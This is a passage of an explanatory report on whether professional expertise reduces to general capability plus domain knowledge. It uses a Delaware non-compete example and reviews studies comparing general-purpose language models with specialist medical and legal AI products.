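# Whether professional expertise is mostly general capability plus domain knowledge

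## What does it mean to call expertise general capability plus domain knowledge?

Professional expertise is the ability to do the work of a trained occupation, such as medicine, law or accounting, to the standard that clients and colleagues expect. Researchers have argued for decades over how much of that ability is specific to the occupation and how much a capable person would bring to any job. The question took on practical importance when companies began selling general-purpose language models, which are trained on broad data and offered for any task. These models have repeatedly matched or beaten AI systems built for a single profession.

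One reading of that record is that a professional is mostly a capable person who has learned a field's facts and rules, so a capable machine with the same facts and rules could do the same work. The rival reading is that much of the skill consists of things that nobody has written down or that only people in one workplace know. Both readings are vague, because "expertise" covers several different things and "mostly" could refer to a share of at least three different things.

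### One legal question, taken apart

Lawyers often have to say whether a contract clause is enforceable. Suppose a sales manager is leaving a software company for a competitor. Her contract names Delaware law as its governing law and contains a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for rivals after she leaves. The clause lasts two years, covers the whole United States, and bars her from any business "similar to" that of the company or its affiliates. She recently moved to California. The company asks its lawyer whether it can stop her from taking the job.

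Some of the skills the lawyer needs would be just as useful in an engineering office. She has to read a long sentence and keep its conditions straight, notice that the word "affiliates" widens the ban, plan the work, and write an answer that an impatient executive can follow. These skills are general capability, the abilities a person or a model brings to tasks in every field.

She also needs to know the law. According to Brennecke's *Covenants Not to Compete*, a Delaware court enforces a non-compete only if it is reasonable in area and duration, advances a legitimate economic interest of the employer, and holds up when that interest is weighed against the harm to the employee. Delaware courts most often approve a length of two years. They have been skeptical of nationwide bans outside the sale of a business, and they have found phrases like "similar to" too vague. The state's Supreme Court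 ruled in February 2026 that an employer must meet the same test when it sues for money instead of a court order, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms That Unreasonable Restrictive Covenants Are Not Enforceable* (2026). In California, non-competes are void, and an employee can sue an employer that tries to enforce one, as Foley & Lardner's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* notes. All of this is domain knowledge, meaning the facts, rules, cases and concepts of a field that someone has written down and a student can learn or look up.

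The written law does not settle the question, though. Delaware judges consider the features of a clause together, so a two-year ban might be reasonable for one county and unreasonable for a continent. Brennecke's cases include a one-year clause that a court found overbroad and a three-year clause that a court found reasonable, but only within northern Delaware. A judge may also narrow an overbroad clause, which lawyers call blue-penciling, or may refuse to. FBT Gibbons' *Delaware Court of Chancery Refuses to Blue Pencil Unreasonable Restrictive Covenants* describes a March 2026 case in which the court refused. A lawyer who has handled many of these disputes has a sense of how this one would go, and of whether the executive wants a lawsuit or just wants to scare the competitor. If she cannot fully explain how she knows, the knowledge is tacit. A sceptic will reply that her sense of judges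 only summarizes published decisions, which anyone can read. The theories of tacit knowledge disagree on roughly this point.

The lawyer also needs procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to carry out the job. She settles which state's law governs before she analyses either. She asks for the signed contract, because the template may differ. She checks whether a court has changed the test since her last memo. Procedural knowledge is kept apart from tacit knowledge here because a checklist can hold a good deal of it. Ducatel (1998), in *Learning and skills in the Knowledge Economy*, uses an older scheme that treats know-what and know-why as mainly codified and know-how and know-who as tacit. The lawyer's procedure falls on both sides of that division, because a checklist is know-how that somebody has codified.

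The last ingredient, institutional knowledge, may decide the case. It covers one organization's files, routines, unwritten rules and lines of decision. Delaware courts do not apply the reasonableness test to a "forfeiture for competition" provision, under which an employee who joins a rival loses deferred pay. Brennecke reports that the state's Supreme Court treats such a provision like any other bargained-for term. If the sales manager has a deferred bonus on those conditions, the company has a hold over her that the non-compete never gave it. Whether she has one can be learned from the company's personnel files, but not from a law library. Much institutional knowledge is in plain writing, and the obstacle for an outsider is getting access to it, whereas the obstacle with tacit knowledge is that nobody can put it into words.

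### How a model comes by each part

A language model gets most of its general capability, along with a large stock of published domain knowledge, in pretraining, when developers expose it to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining stores reasoning skill and factual knowledge in the same set of numbers, and the two can't be cleanly separated afterwards, so it is hard to credit a result to one or the other.

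Developers can then train the model further on material from one field, which is called domain tuning. The report's example is a general model that is later trained on a large set of radiological images.

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers, leaving the model itself unchanged. This is useful in law, for example. Brennecke wrote while litigation over the US Federal Trade Commission's nationwide ban on non-competes was still running. Foley & Lardner report that the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. A model whose training data ended after Brennecke wrote but before the appeal was dropped would give the software company outdated advice unless a search added the newer page to its input.

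Retrieval is often one part of a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, files and memory during a task (the safety report calls this "scaffolding"). A harness can also supply procedures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a format called Skills, in which folders of instructions, reference documents and small programs tell a model how to do a kind of job. The model starts with only each folder's name and description, about 50 tokens per folder (a token is a word or part of one). If a folder appears relevant, the model opens its main file of around 500 tokens, and it loads the longer reference files only when needed. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026), hundreds of procedures can therefore be available without crowding the model's input.

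These parts make it possible to sell a specialist product without a specialist model, meaning one trained for a single field. The product can instead wrap a general model in retrieval, a harness and a good deal of professional know-how. The legal AI company Harvey has tried both approaches. OpenAI describes working with Harvey on a custom-trained model of case law. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that it was adding general models from Anthropic and Google, and a year later it listed general models from three developers. Its product breaks a lawyer's request into sub-tasks, picks a model, and combines the outputs. Grupen (2026), in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, says the company uses several models because no single model is best at everything. So when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Harvey and another legal product, Legora, had reason to welcome it, and Artificial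 Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) included their comments on how it would help legal AI.

If Harvey's product beats a bare chatbot at contract review, that is evidence that the product built around the model helps. It does not show that law needs its own model. Headlines that use the word "specialist" rarely make clear whether the test was of a specialist model or of a general model inside a specialist product.

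Most such tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare models. Some come from vendors, such as the legal set in Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024). The safety report warns of an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results overstate how useful a system is in practice, partly because models may have seen the questions in training and partly because the tasks are narrow. Benchmarks are also limited as tests of expertise. A question about the sales manager would have to include her contract and bonus plan, or nobody could mark the answer, so whoever wrote it would already have done the institutional part of the work.

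### Two views that could each be wrong

The general-capability view is that general capability plus accessible domain knowledge accounts for most professional performance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to this view in a January 2026 essay that, Fortune (2026) reports, described AI as a general substitute for labor. One argument for the view is based on how people change careers. According to saanyaojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei argues that workers who lose one profession normally move into a neighbouring one that needs similar general abilities, such as from finance into consulting or law. If professional skill were mostly specific to the profession, those moves should be ruinous. But a banker who goes into law spends years in law school and then starts at the bottom, which weakens the argument.

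The specialized-expertise view is that a large part of professional performance depends on tacit, procedural or institutional knowledge that general capability does not replace. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* illustrates this view by asking who should file your taxes, a math genius working from first principles or a tax professional who has filed thousands of returns. The expected answer is the professional. Anthropic's earlier *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) claimed that real work requires procedural knowledge and organizational context. Both claims should be discounted somewhat, because Anthropic is promoting Skills, which are folders of text files, as the way to supply this knowledge. Skills also count against the view, because if a folder of text files can turn the math genius into a competent tax preparer, the missing knowledge was something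 a person could write down.

Either view becomes untestable if its defenders can call whatever a model has learned "domain knowledge", or whatever it still gets wrong "tacit". To prevent this, domain knowledge has to mean material that an outsider could obtain before the test. Suppose a model with only that material does whole pieces of work, and experienced practitioners, marking blind, rate them as highly as their colleagues' work. General capability has then replaced the tacit part of expertise, regardless of how practitioners do the work themselves.

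### What "mostly" is a share of

People who say that expertise is mostly one thing may be talking about why some working professionals do better than others, what beginners lack, or what somebody must add to a capable AI model before it can do the job.

An invented example shows how the three ingredients can vary separately. A law firm marks memos on the sales manager's case out of 100, with some of the marks assigned to each ingredient. Two of its associates each write a memo, as do a brilliant physics graduate on her first day and a general-purpose model with no access to the client's files.

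| Ingredient | Marks available | Strong associate | Weaker associate | Physics graduate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 30 | 30 | 18 | 30 | 29 |
| Domain knowledge | 35 | 34 | 33 | 2 | 33 |
| Tacit knowledge | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Procedural knowledge | 10 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Institutional knowledge | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 96 | 82 | 37 | 76 |

The associates are 14 marks apart, and 12 of those marks come from general capability. The graduate is 59 marks behind the strong associate, and 32 of those come from domain knowledge. The model is 20 marks behind the strong associate, and 15 of those come from institutional knowledge. So whether expertise at this firm is mostly general capability, knowledge of the law, or access to the client's files depends on who is being compared. A personnel manager choosing between applicants cares about the gap between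 the associates, a law school about the graduate's gap, and a company thinking of replacing its lawyers about the model's gap.

The spread also depends on which people are compared. Both associates passed the same bar exam, so they differ little in legal knowledge. If the firm had hired people at random, legal knowledge would have explained most of the differences between them, even though the work would have been the same.

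The table is also misleading because it adds the marks. A defender of the general-capability view could cite the model's 76 marks to the strong associate's 96, but the client would answer that a memo that misses the bonus plan gives the wrong advice and is worth little, however well it reads. When one missing ingredient spoils the whole, performance is more like a product than a sum. A zero for any ingredient makes the total zero, so we can't say what share each one contributes. It is then more useful to ask which ingredient is holding the work back. Real jobs fall somewhere between the sum and the product.

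### What would count as evidence

With the terms fixed, some findings would favour the general-capability view:

- New general models, with no training aimed at a profession, keep overtaking the models that developers trained for it, and do so in one profession after another.
- Scores in unrelated professions rise together as models improve.
- Among people already in a job, tests of general ability predict who does it well, even between workers who know equally much about it.
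- A model with a field's public documents and ordinary tools does whole jobs, from the client's first message to the finished product, about as well as experienced practitioners.

Others would favour the specialized-expertise view:

- A domain-tuned model keeps its lead after the general model gets the same documents and the same harness.
- Experts lose most of their advantage a short step outside their own speciality.
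- Professionals do worse for a while after changing employers, although their ability and their field are the same as before.
- Models fail most on work that turns on tacit or institutional knowledge, and those failures persist while general scores climb.

Several results that commentators often quote are weak evidence for either view. Passing a licensing exam mostly shows domain knowledge and the ability to apply it to tidy facts, which a model could have under either view. When a specialist product outperforms a bare general model, the advantage could come from its training, its documents or its harness. Slow adoption in a profession may reflect tacit skill that models lack, but it may equally reflect licensing rules, or clients who want a person they can sue if the advice is wrong.

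## How often do general models beat specialist systems?

General-purpose models beat specialist systems often enough that a hospital or law firm can't assume the specialist product is better, but the results are too mixed to give a rate. Three recent comparisons matter most. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, general models clearly beat two specialist medical products. In a second study, run the same month, physicians clearly preferred one of those products to the general models. In law, three specialist products and ChatGPT scored within four points of each other. Whoever runs a comparison chooses the questions, the systems and the date, so a count of wins across studies would mostly reflect those choices.

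The claim that general models overtake specialist ones dates from an earlier generation of models. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* recounts how, from 2018 on, developers built a series of biomedical models in the belief that training on a field's own text always gives better results in that field. The best-known specialist models were Google's Med-PaLM 2 for medicine and Bloomberg's BloombergGPT for finance, both from 2023. GPT-4, a general model OpenAI released the same year, became the standard counterexample. In medicine the evidence came from Medprompt, a prompting method that shows a general model worked examples similar to the question, has it write out its reasoning, and asks several times with the answer options shuffled. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Medprompt could match or beat medical domain tuning on standard tests. *OpenMedLM* (2024)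 made a similar case for open-source models, and commentators often say that general models matched or beat BloombergGPT too. Some reviewers still disagree. *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* credits tuned models such as Med-PaLM 2 with superior medical knowledge.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) compared two products that doctors already use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search switched on. OpenEvidence searches curated medical sources and answers with citations (*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*). It is free for verified US clinicians and carries advertising. UpToDate Expert AI comes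 with a subscription that costs an individual about $699 a year.

The researchers used three sets of questions. They drew 500 from MedQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Another 500 came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, which uses a grader to check each answer against criteria that physicians helped write. The last 100 were real queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its own privacy-compliant version of GPT. Twelve US physicians scored the answers to these queries from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians rating each answer without knowing which system had written it. For this last test, the researchers also included the AI summary that Google shows above its search results.

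TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* lists the scores on the two public tests, and the physicians' ratings are in the authors' replies to the journal's reviewers.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinical queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
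| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The MedQA column is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude's lead over OpenEvidence is three questions out of 500. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study posted in December 2025, tested the general models of that autumn. GPT-5 scored 96.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.4%, each slightly higher than the newer model that replaced it in the final paper. A test on which newer models score slightly below older ones probably can't separate systems that are a point or two apart.

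The physicians' ratings are harder to dismiss. Each of the twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical products. They agreed much less about individual answers. The reported agreement statistic was 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two raters' scores were within a point of each other about nine times in ten, but that isn't hard to achieve on a four-point scale with averages above 3. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the score of any single answer.

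UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. The systems did not differ detectably in how often they gave harmful advice or made things up. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, averaging 2.84, and the paper concludes that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The paper's later count of raters' notes on low-scoring answers makes this doubtful. OpenEvidence had 13 complaints about disorganized writing, the most of any system, but it also had 15 about missing clinical content and 12 about missing safety-critical information, which is more than a problem of style. The notes were optional, so the counts are rough.

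### The objections

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports, which are unusually sharp. One reviewer thought the original manuscript had fundamental flaws. OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and another OpenAI model had scored highest. The reviewer also objected that no physician had looked at any of the answers, and that any of the general models might have been trained on the public questions. The researchers had used the clinical products through a web browser but the general models through an API, a direct connection for software, so hidden settings could have affected the comparison.

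The authors added the 100 clinical queries and the twelve physicians in response. Nobody had published those queries before, which deals with the worry about training data. They replaced the single grader on HealthBench with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so the models being compared were also the graders. The reviewer still objected and wanted the human ratings to be the main evidence. The authors agreed, and the final paper treats HealthBench as supplementary. They couldn't fix the browser problem because the clinical products offered no public API. They also turned down a suggestion to match the length and format of the answers. They argued that the way a product presents information is part of what a clinician uses.

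The two versions of the paper show how much the grading matters. Between the preprint and the published study, OpenEvidence's score on HealthBench fell from 74.3 to 62.6, and UpToDate's fell from 75.2 to 61.3. According to the paper, the researchers collected the clinical products' answers to the public tests in autumn 2025 and went back to the products in February 2026 only for the clinical queries. So the drop of 12 to 14 points apparently came from grading the same answers differently. The collection dates also mean that the published comparison on the public tests is between products from autumn and models from winter. That difference in timing doesn't explain the general models' lead, because the autumn models had led too.

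The vendors complained in public. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asked the journal to retract the paper and apologize. The company claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its API to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reported the same accusations of bias. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules, but declined to say more. The preprint does disclose that he holds equity in three companies and consults for Google, whose model came first on two of the three tests. Any such interest could have influenced the choice of questions, but it seems less likely to have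 influenced the twelve physicians, who didn't know whose answers they were reading.

OpenEvidence's complaint about contaminated public tests is fair for MedQA and HealthBench, though the company still uses them. In September 2026 it advertised a perfect MedQA score for its new Darwin model (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). UpToDate's owners made the better point that nobody outside the team can reproduce the result on the clinical queries, because the team released its scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set.

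Two outside researchers whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, both thought the clinical queries were the most convincing part. Ghassemi cautioned, however, that physicians may have liked the frontier models' fluent, conversational writing. If so, some of the gap reflects a preference for good prose, which the study did not rule out because it deliberately left formats unmatched.

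### Real-POCQi, and the opposite result

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* and got the opposite answer. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on Real-POCQi ("real-world point-of-care queries"), a set of 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence during one week of June 2026. The general models could again search the web, and this time the researchers reached every system, including OpenEvidence, through an API.

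The graders were 149 practising physicians from 36 states. Each saw questions from their own specialty, with answers from two unnamed systems side by side in identical formatting, and judged which answer was better on five criteria. The researchers then calculated each system's win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. Graders rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points. They saw no difference in the rest. The main results average the win differences over all three opponents, for graders who saw the answers without citations.

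| Judged on | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence 24.7 percentage points more often than they preferred its rivals, though most of those preferences were mild. This difference doesn't measure how much more often OpenEvidence was right. When the researchers counted only "much better" as a win, it fell to 9.6 points. The graders took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and make five judgments, which is enough time for a specialist to spot a wrong drug but not to check many references.

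The company's role in the study is an obvious concern. OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the people it contacted completed the evaluation. However, none of the authors is affiliated with the company, and they wrote the statistical plan in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. They also published all the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone who doubts the results can have other physicians regrade the answers.

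About half the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognized its style. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 33.8 points among these graders and 22.6 among those without accounts, so familiarity seems to explain only part of its lead. Length also had some effect. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its deficit on accuracy disappeared when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence kept a lead of 17.2 points even when its answers were shorter.

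The source of the questions is a bigger problem than the payment. All 620 came from people who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. Published examples include when to recheck a blood-sugar measure after a birth, and what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. The researchers excluded follow-up questions and requests for translation, documentation or summaries. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general model. If many physicians do the same, a sample from OpenEvidence contains more of the questions it handles well. The NYU sample has the opposite bias, since it came from people who had chosen to ask a version of GPT.

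### How the two studies could both be right

Feng and colleagues list several possible reasons for the disagreement, including the different questions, the small number of graders at NYU, the lack of matching by specialty, and the difference between scoring an answer alone and comparing two. They couldn't test these because the NYU queries aren't public. But the two studies overlap in two places, which narrows the possible explanations.

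Both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro. NYU's raters scored it well above OpenEvidence, while Feng's graders preferred OpenEvidence. The second team's use of newer general models therefore can't be the only reason the result reversed. If anything, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 should have made the second comparison harder for OpenEvidence.

As a check, Feng's team also had physicians compare answers to 187 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench, and OpenEvidence won again, by 14.1 points on accuracy. The margin was smaller than on questions from OpenEvidence's own users, so the origin of the questions may explain part of its lead. The origin can't explain the whole lead, because OpenEvidence lost badly on questions from the same benchmark in the *Nature Medicine* study.

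The remaining possible explanations are the product, the way the researchers collected its answers, and the grading. OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers date from September 2025 in the first study and June 2026 in the second, and a company growing that fast may well have improved its product in nine months. The first team also had to work through a web page. Feng's team used the API to avoid the formatting and cut-off problems that copying from a web page can cause, and bad formatting would be consistent with OpenEvidence's poor marks for clarity at NYU. Grading could matter because an answer scored against criteria written in advance earns points for meeting them, while a specialist comparing two answers can reward whatever seems useful. The use of AI models as judges is a less likely explanation, because when Feng's team had the three general models judge the same pairs as the physicians,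 the models generally picked the same winner.

A decisive test would give the NYU queries to the June version of OpenEvidence and have specialists compare the answers in matched formatting. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to conclude that neither kind of system has a stable lead on everyday clinical questions. Vinay Prasad, in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, called the *Nature Medicine* results obsolete on publication because the newest answers in them were already four months old. He is right about the ranking of particular models, but the disagreement over method will stay relevant for longer because whoever runs the next comparison will face the same choices.

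Neither result is strong evidence about domain tuning, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't publish how their products work. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on the quality of its sources, as one would expect from a good medical library. Feng and colleagues credit engineering and customization for a particular group of users, and say that general models could serve the same purpose.

### Other tests in medicine

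Smaller studies have mixed results. *Battle of the Bots* compared 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence, a specialist product, and Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant, came out on top, closely followed by ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result doesn't clearly favor either side. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, medical models mostly failed to beat several general ones, although MedGemma-27B often came second. The researchers warn against concluding that medical tuning doesn't work, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. The same caution applies to nearly every comparison of this kind, since a tuned model may lose to a general one simply because it is built on an older model.

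The same mismatch can make a specialist system look better than it is. A blinded expert panel gave *GastroGPT*, a model built for digestive medicine, an average score of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. Its developers ran the test on ten simulated cases, and the general models in it have long since been replaced.

A reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* paper raised a further exception, a safety test called NOHARM, on which a specialist system very narrowly beat the best general model. OpenEvidence (2026) promoted a different finding from that project, that physicians who could use any tool chose its product in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots combined in 19.8%. Those figures show which tools physicians preferred, not whether they got better answers.

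On exam questions, general models and specialist systems now differ little because almost all of them get close to full marks. OpenEvidence's Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly in the company's MedQA test, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Darwin therefore led by about two to six questions. The company also reported that Darwin won on three other tests, including NOHARM. It ran all four tests itself, and only selected partners and researchers can use the model, so independent confirmation may take a while.

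### Legal research

The most useful comparison in law is the legal research study in Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, asked three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT 200 questions about US law. Six large law firms helped write the questions and the reference answers. Lawyers at another US firm answered the same questions using any research tool they liked except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

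The legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored six points higher on authoritativeness, which measures whether answers cite valid and relevant sources. Authoritativeness counted for 40% of the total, so this added only about two and a half points to their overall score. All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, with Counsel Stack first and the legal products ahead of ChatGPT on average. The lawyers scored 69%.

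ChatGPT cited better sources than the legal products in just one category, questions that depended on very recent information. It searched the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases. This usually helps by keeping out bad sources, but it fails when the database is out of date. ChatGPT was also the only participant whose scores didn't fall when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions.

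The lawyers' last place somewhat understates how well they did. Their answers were shorter and lost marks for omitting points in the reference answer, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products did. They also beat the products on four of the ten types of question. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognized these as securities terms and got full marks. AI products took the question to be about real estate, or missed the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%. A glossary could have defined both words, but a reader would first have had to notice that they needed looking up.

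Vals AI collected the answers in the first three weeks of July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so its figures describe the products as they were 15 months ago. The legal products were also partly self-selected, because vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Some vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals study skipped this one. The test also didn't use the products' specialized workflows. Each product got a single question with no follow-up, which Vals AI admits is not how lawyers do research. This probably held back the legal products more than ChatGPT, since their customers are paying in large part for the workflow.

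None of these studies tested financial work. BloombergGPT is still the usual example in finance, but a comparison of two models from 2023 is of little use to a bank choosing a system today. The record below therefore covers only medicine and law. Funding information for the *Nature Medicine* study comes from its preprint.

| Comparison | What was compared | Who paid | Who graded | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
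| Vishwanath and colleagues, MedQA | Two clinical products (OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI) against three general models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6) on 500 exam questions | US and Korean government grants, Keck Foundation | Answer key | General models, with Claude barely ahead |
| Vishwanath and colleagues, HealthBench | The same systems on 500 health prompts | As above | The three general models, by majority vote | General models |
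| Vishwanath and colleagues, clinical queries | The same systems and Google AI Overview on 100 queries from NYU clinicians | As above | 12 blinded physicians | General models |
| Feng and colleagues, Real-POCQi | OpenEvidence against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 queries from OpenEvidence users | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the graders | 149 blinded physicians, matched by specialty | OpenEvidence |
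| Feng and colleagues, HealthBench | The same systems on 187 health questions | As above | 130 physicians from the same group | OpenEvidence, by less |
| OpenEvidence, MedQA | Darwin against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 660 exam questions | OpenEvidence | Answer key | OpenEvidence, by less than one point |
| Vals AI, legal research | Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage against ChatGPT and lawyers on 200 questions | Vals AI names no funder, but has at least one participant as a customer | Blinded lawyers and law librarians | Level on accuracy; legal products slightly ahead overall |

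## Why do general models overtake specialist ones?

In medicine and law, general models seem to overtake specialist ones mainly because the specialist model in a comparison is often built on an older general model. This fits the evidence better than a popular argument drawn from Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The essay gives less reason to expect general models to win than people tend to assume, because it describes a different contest from the one between general and specialist models.

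### The bitter lesson

Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan around the computers they have. When computing power is limited, the natural way to improve a program is to build in what people already know about the problem. Sutton grants that this always helps in the short term, but later the improvement levels off, and a simpler method with far more computing power overtakes it. He names search and learning as two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

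In his first case, chess, most researchers had tried to program in a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a machine relying on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, once programmers combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, then discarded them for neural networks that assume very little in advance.

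In all four cases, the losing programs were ones into which people had written their own understanding. None lost because it had learned from too narrow a range of data. The winners in chess and Go were highly specialized, and the machine that beat Kasparov could only play chess. AlphaZero, which a 2026 Econlib commentary cites as clean evidence for Sutton, learned its games by playing against itself.

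Sutton's argument does not clearly count against domain tuning. A developer who trains a model on millions of medical documents is using learning and computation, as Sutton recommends, and the main human contribution is the choice of documents. His argument does count against the hand-written parts of a specialist product, such as a fixed workflow, and he warns that time spent on such parts leaves less for methods that scale. But Sutton also wanted agents that discover things for themselves rather than contain what people have discovered. Language models trained on human writing contain many human discoveries, so his argument does not fully support either general or specialist ones.

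### A lead that runs out

Domain tuning, like built-in knowledge, can help at first and then stop helping. Suppose a general model scores 70 out of 100 on a medical test, and a company tunes it on medical text to launch a specialist model that scores 76. If general models improve by 1 point a month, the newest one catches up after six months and is 6 points ahead after a year, even though the tuning did add the 6 points the company claimed.

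The company could repeat the tuning on each new general model. If the gain stays at 6 points, each specialist keeps its lead until the general model it was built from is six months old. But the gain might shrink as general models improve. If tuning removes a fifth of the remaining errors, it adds 6 points to a score of 70 but only 2 points to a score of 90. A 2-point lead lasts two months, which may be less time than the company needs to tune and test a medical model.

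| Months after launch | Newest general model | Specialist tuned once, at launch | Specialist retuned that month, fixed gain | Specialist retuned that month, a fifth of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 6 | 76 | 76 | 82 | 80.8 |
| 12 | 82 | 76 | 88 | 85.6 |
| 20 | 90 | 76 | 96 | 92 |

Something like this happened in law. In August 2024, Harvey announced that its proprietary models significantly outperformed public ones on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks. Less than a year later, it reported that seven models beat the system it had originally tested. The parallel is loose, because Harvey had put those seven models inside its own software and optimized them for it. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that base models' scores rose from 60% for the GPT-4o generation to 90% for the GPT-5 generation, a little under 2 points a month going by the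 dates of the first and last announcements. All of these figures are Harvey's own.

The age of the base model probably explains a good deal in medicine too. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested models on real clinical text, found that most medical models trailed their general counterparts and attributed part of the gap to outdated base models. Size is a less reliable explanation. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the medical model MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. In *AR-BENCH* (2026), a test of finding and correcting errors in court judgments, legal models lost even to general models of similar size.

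### The same base model, with and without tuning

Researchers can control for age and size by testing a tuned model against the model its developers started from. MedGemma suits this well because Google made it by further training its open model, Gemma 3, on medical text and images.

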